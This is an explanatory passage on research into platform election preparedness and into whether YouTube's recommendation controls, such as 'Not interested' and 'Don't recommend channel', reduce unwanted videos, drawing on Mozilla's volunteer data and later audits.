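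Eric Mugendi and Rabiu Alhassan report that Meta, which owns Facebook, had no trusted local partner for Liberia's 2023 election and relied on fact-checkers outside the country. As a result, election information on Facebook was often missing or poor, while local election monitors found false claims spreading.

Ricks and Madung proposed regulating how widely messages travel rather than having governments weaken encryption, which prevents anyone outside a conversation from reading it. WhatsApp could limit group sizes and forwarding, prompt users to pause before sharing to a public group, and test broadcast features for risks before launch. It could also give researchers information about groups without revealing the messages. They also raised a problem with Telegram that Ricks had found at TikTok. Telegram prohibits political advertising but lets advertisers reach public channels with more than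 1,000 members, and outsiders lack the data to check whether it enforces the ban.

Three elections chosen for their difficulties cannot show that platforms are "consistently" unprepared. The broader evidence came from a companion report by Madung alone, *Platforms, Promises and Politics*, which the Mozilla Foundation (2024) published the same day. Madung reviewed more than 200 announcements that Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X made about elections in 27 countries between 2016 and 2023. Of the 197 measures for specific places, at least 62 percent applied only to the United States or Europe. Some of the rest looked copied; for example, TikTok's policy for Brazil's 2022 election covered voting by mail, which Brazil does not have.

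These figures show where companies made promises, but not how much they spent or whether the measures worked, so Mozilla's description of the measures as "ineffective" rests mainly on the case studies. Madung also found that companies seldom disclosed their spending, which makes the claim of underinvestment hard to check.

Mozilla cited both publications in a campaign that asked WhatsApp for more than Ricks and Madung had requested. The campaign asked the company to disable its Communities feature, limit broadcast lists to 50 people and let users message those lists only twice a day. Mozilla also planned to add more countries to the casebook over the following year and offered to pay contributors, but *Mozilla's Elections Casebook* (Mozilla Foundation, 2024) lists only the original three.

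## Do YouTube's user controls work, and how did her study test them?

For the TikTok report, Ricks and Geurkink had only the posts they could find from outside the platform. For Ricks's next large study, on YouTube, thousands of volunteers let Mozilla record what the platform recommended to them. She and Jesse McCrosky used these data to test four buttons people can use to reject recommendations: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" and "Remove from watch history". All four reduced unwanted recommendations somewhat, but none came close to stopping them.

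### The 2021 report on regretted videos

Mozilla collected the data through RegretsReporter, a browser extension it launched in 2020. In the first version, volunteers clicked an icon to report a video they regretted watching and could include the last few YouTube pages they had visited. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) drew on 37,380 volunteers, of whom 1,662 sent 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021.

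YouTube had recommended the video in 71 percent of the reports. That figure means little by itself, because a YouTube executive had said that recommendations drove at least 70 percent of viewing time. A more telling result is that volunteers were 40 percent more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. The rate of reports was also 60 percent higher in countries where English is not the main language.

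McCrosky and Geurkink wrote this report and did not name Ricks in its acknowledgements, so she should not get credit for these numbers. They acknowledged that their volunteers were not typical users and that the report could describe what YouTube recommended but not why. They also planned to give volunteers a quicker way to reach YouTube's controls, and Mozilla built the next study around that feature.

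### What users said about the controls

Ricks and McCrosky's study, *Does This Button Work?*, appeared on September 20, 2022, and combined a survey with an experiment. Ricks led the survey and interviews. According to Mozilla, McCrosky, a Mozilla researcher, led the data analysis with help from Chico Camargo and other computer scientists at Exeter University and from the Finnish office of ThoughtWorks. Ricks and McCrosky also credited Geurkink with leadership in designing the project.

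Mozilla invited people to take the survey when they installed the extension, and 2,757 completed it between December 2021 and April 2022. Mozilla asked them to recall a time they had tried to control their recommendations, what they did and whether anything changed. In May 2022 the researchers interviewed five respondents, chosen at random from those who were willing.

For Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’*, the researchers excluded 596 responses that did not mention YouTube's controls. Among the remaining respondents, 39.3 percent felt using the controls had not changed their recommendations at all, 27.6 percent felt it had, and 23.0 percent described mixed results. The researchers did not explain the other 10 percent. In the mixed group, the most common complaint was that unwanted videos went away and then gradually came back. Others found that "Don't recommend channel" removed the channel,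 but similar videos appeared from other channels.

These results don't generalize to all YouTube users, because the respondents had chosen to install a tool for reporting regrets, and the researchers assumed that many wanted to vent about the platform. The researchers collected no demographic data that might have shown how unusual the group was. Mozilla was less careful on its campaign page, *Does this button work?*, where it told visitors that people feel the controls do not change their recommendations "at all," although about half of the respondents in this analysis had noticed at least some change.

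Many respondents had found ways around the controls. The researchers counted 224 mentions of avoiding or ignoring certain videos, 184 of using the search bar to steer the algorithm, and 73 of creating a new account to watch certain videos. Some people skipped videos they wanted to see because they feared getting too many like them. Ricks's part of the study treated such tactics as a form of user resistance, in which people with less knowledge and power than the platform try to take back some control. She had been interested in this since her thesis, and the first scholar cited is Taina Bucher, whom she had talked to as a student. The interpretation is more convincing for people who gave up videos they wanted to watch than for the interviewee who logged out to watch Super Bowl commercials, which seems more like routine upkeep.

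### How the experiment worked

Survey respondents could not know what YouTube would have recommended if they had done nothing. To find out, the researchers needed a comparison group.

The new version of RegretsReporter added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations. Mozilla randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its four existing feedback signals, such as a dislike. In the control group, pressing it sent nothing. The sixth group did not see the button, so the researchers could measure how often people gave feedback without it.

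The analysis covered 22,722 participants from December 2, 2021, to June 26, 2022. Of these, 6,147 used the button to reject at least one video. They rejected 30,314 videos in all, about five each.

The researchers then paired each rejected video with every video YouTube later recommended to the same person. If someone rejects a video skeptical of vaccines and is then recommended a cat video, a music video and another video skeptical of vaccines, that makes three pairs, and only the last is a bad recommendation. The researchers had enough information to analyze about 163 million pairs. Twenty-four assistants at Exeter labeled 44,434 of them by hand, and a machine learning model estimated how similar the videos were in the rest.

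The bad recommendation rate is the share of pairs in which the second video was too similar to the first. Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* gave the rate for each arm, and Mozilla's campaign page gave the share of bad recommendations each control prevented:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendation rate | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (control arm) | 39% | n/a |
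| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |

The share prevented is the control rate minus an arm's rate, divided by the control rate. For "Don't recommend channel," that is (39 − 22) ÷ 39, or about 44 percent. Mozilla presumably calculated its 43 percent from unrounded rates, which would also explain the small differences in the other rows. The rates are percentages of video pairs, although Tubefilter described them as percentages of participants.

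### Why the rate was also 2.3 percent

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that, without feedback, about 2.3 percent of what YouTube recommended resembled something the user had rejected. The researchers used their model to estimate this rate over all pairs in the control arm. It is far lower than the 39 percent that a reader might mistakenly take from the table.

The difference comes from how the researchers chose pairs for the assistants to label. Most videos on YouTube have nothing to do with any particular rejected video, so a random sample would have consisted almost entirely of acceptable pairs. The assistants labeled random pairs for the first few days. After that, the researchers mostly gave them pairs with a wide range of predicted probabilities of being bad, to help train and check the model, and this greatly increased the proportion of bad pairs. The researchers said in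 a footnote that the 39 percent was not representative of all recommendations, but that comparisons between the arms were still valid.

The ranking of the buttons is probably right, but the exact percentages are less certain. Suppose 1,000 pairs in the control arm include 23 bad ones, and the assistants see all 23 but only 36 of the acceptable ones. They would record a bad rate of 39 percent (23 out of 59). If a button cut the bad pairs to 10, and the assistants saw those 10 and 36 acceptable ones, they would record 22 percent (10 out of 46). These are the rates in the table, but the button would have prevented 13 of 23 bad recommendations, or 57 percent. Mozilla's claim that even the best control prevented "less than half" therefore depends on how the researchers sampled pairs from each arm.

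A simpler test, which requires no judgments about similarity, is how often YouTube recommended the rejected video's channel again. In the control group, about 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from that channel, compared with about 0.1 percent among people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel." The feature therefore removed roughly three-quarters of these recommendations, though its name implies it should remove them all. Some participants may have watched the channel again after finding it through a search, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case. The same pattern appeared within a week of the rejection.

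### Would an easier button help?

YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the extension's button took one. Participants who had the button sent about 80 feedback signals per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. Feedback rates varied so much between participants that this difference was not statistically significant. Among participants who had given feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

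Mozilla overstated the result when it called it "clear" that the button more than doubled feedback. The 50-signal cutoff excluded people based on how much feedback they gave, which is what the study was measuring. An easier button would push some people past the cutoff, and once they are excluded, random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. It is still plausible that people use a one-click button more, especially people who installed an extension with that button. But more feedback improves recommendations only if YouTube acts on it.

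### YouTube's reply

YouTube objected to the standard the researchers used. "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said, explaining that doing so could create echo chambers. She added that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work (Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*).

This is a fair criticism of the bad recommendation rate, which counts any later video on a similar subject against the control. The researchers had already conceded in their methodology that one click perhaps should not suppress a topic forever, but they argued that the controls ought to work because YouTube offered no other tools against unwanted recommendations. But the reply does not explain why rejected channels kept appearing, when the control for rejecting a channel is supposed to block it.

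Mozilla had its own interests involving Google, which owns YouTube. Its Firefox browser competes with Google's Chrome. Mozilla also disclosed in 2021 that Google is the default search engine in Firefox in many regions.

### The experiment with simulated users

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a much more favorable result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. In August 2022 they ran 140 automated accounts, one of which failed. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as antitheism or the political right, by which point YouTube was recommending more of them. It then tried one strategy 40 times to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations before and after.

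"Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average. It cut antitheism's share from 42 percent to 2 percent, but the samples were small. Each strategy had five accounts per topic, so this was a drop from 21 to 1 out of 50 recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" removed 49 percent on average. The topic's share grew on accounts that only refreshed the page.

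Repetition probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. The automated accounts rejected videos on the same topic whenever it appeared on the homepage, up to 40 times. Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and Mozilla counted every similar video after a single rejection as bad.

The automated accounts also did nothing else while clicking. A real person can reject a video and watch a similar one the next day, giving YouTube contradictory signals. Liu and colleagues pointed out that Mozilla's participants could also use YouTube's own buttons. Random assignment should spread such behavior evenly across the arms, but if people in the control arm used the real buttons, this would have lowered the control rate and made the tested signals look weaker.

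The 88 percent figure applies only to the homepage. None of the strategies had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, probably because those depend heavily on what the person is watching. Mozilla's overall rates covered both places, and its researchers also found the controls slightly more effective on the homepage. The automated runs averaged less than six hours, probably too short to detect the slow return of unwanted videos that some of Ricks's respondents described.

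It is harder to explain why "Not interested" came first in one study and last in the other. Each click on it may be a weak signal that adds up over many clicks, while one click on "Don't recommend channel" removes a whole source of similar videos. This can't fully explain the difference, because in Mozilla's data "Don't recommend channel" also reduced similar videos from other channels the most. Neither study tested how the effect grows with each click.

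The two results are compatible if persistent clicking can clear a topic from the homepage but occasional clicking does little. The Michigan result also weakens YouTube's defense, because "Not interested" removed videos from channels on which the accounts had never used it. In practice, the button worked on something close to a topic.

### Newer evidence, mostly from TikTok

No newer audit of YouTube's buttons appears to have been published. The closest study is *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested TikTok using automated accounts in its mobile app. The researchers copied an account's viewing history onto new accounts, then had the copies behave differently. When a copy kept watching cooking videos, they made up 30.5 percent of its feed. Skipping them reduced the share to 16 percent, and marking them "Not interested" reduced it to 4.75 percent, 84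 percent less than with continued watching.

The improvement did not always last. In 5 of 15 runs, accounts that had used "Not interested" but later went back to watching the topic got significantly more of it than accounts that kept using the button. Kaplan and colleagues stressed that the control can have a measurable effect and still disappoint real users, who are less persistent than a program. Some participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found platforms slow or ineffective in responding to "Not interested," the explicit feedback they used most.

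*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that automated accounts often behave unrealistically and that audit findings can go out of date quickly. Both YouTube experiments date from 2022, so neither can show how well the buttons work now.

### What Ricks and McCrosky asked for

The researchers wanted YouTube to explain beside each control what it does. They also wanted YouTube to let people exclude keywords, channels and types of content, and to give this feedback more weight than watch time. Ricks told Engadget that inferring preferences from passive data collection was "a little bit of a paternalistic way to operate" when platforms could ask people what they want. The proposal would give users more of the agency the white paper had called for, though someone who blocks every opposing view would create the echo chamber YouTube warned about.

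Later research strengthened the case for making the controls easier to find. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who used YouTube and estimated that 44 percent did not know "Not interested" existed. Only about 35 percent knew of "Don't recommend channel."

In May 2026, YouTube began offering users in the United States a feed they create by typing a description of what they want to see, according to Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026). PPC Land describes it as an experimental feed alongside the normal Home feed. YouTube says on its help page that videos people watch there may also influence their Home recommendations. The feature lets people state their interests in advance, as Mozilla had wanted, but it does not make the old buttons more effective. There is no sign that Mozilla's study prompted the feature, and X and Instagram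 were building similar tools (Social Media Today).

Ricks and McCrosky's other demands were that YouTube share more data for research and provide tools for simulating how recommendations respond to different inputs. They had relied on volunteers because YouTube's official data interface did not show what it recommended to individuals. A new interface for researchers in 2022 did not show this either, and Mozilla could not have used it because YouTube admitted only academics. YouTube announced access for civil society researchers the following year.

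The EU's Digital Services Act, which the European Parliament adopted in July 2022, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. The largest platforms must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling, which lets people turn personalization off but not correct it. The law also entitles vetted researchers to request internal data for studying systemic risks, though the detailed rules for this took effect only in October 2025. Such data could show how YouTube weighs each button, but it is unclear whether anyone has requested them for that purpose.

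Finally, Ricks and McCrosky asked lawmakers to protect researchers who, without a platform's permission, collect data from volunteers, scrape it or use fake accounts to gather it. Facebook had already cut off New York University's Ad Observatory, which gathered data from volunteers much as RegretsReporter did. The European law gives approved researchers a way to get data from the platform, but not the general legal protection that Ricks and McCrosky wanted for studies like theirs.
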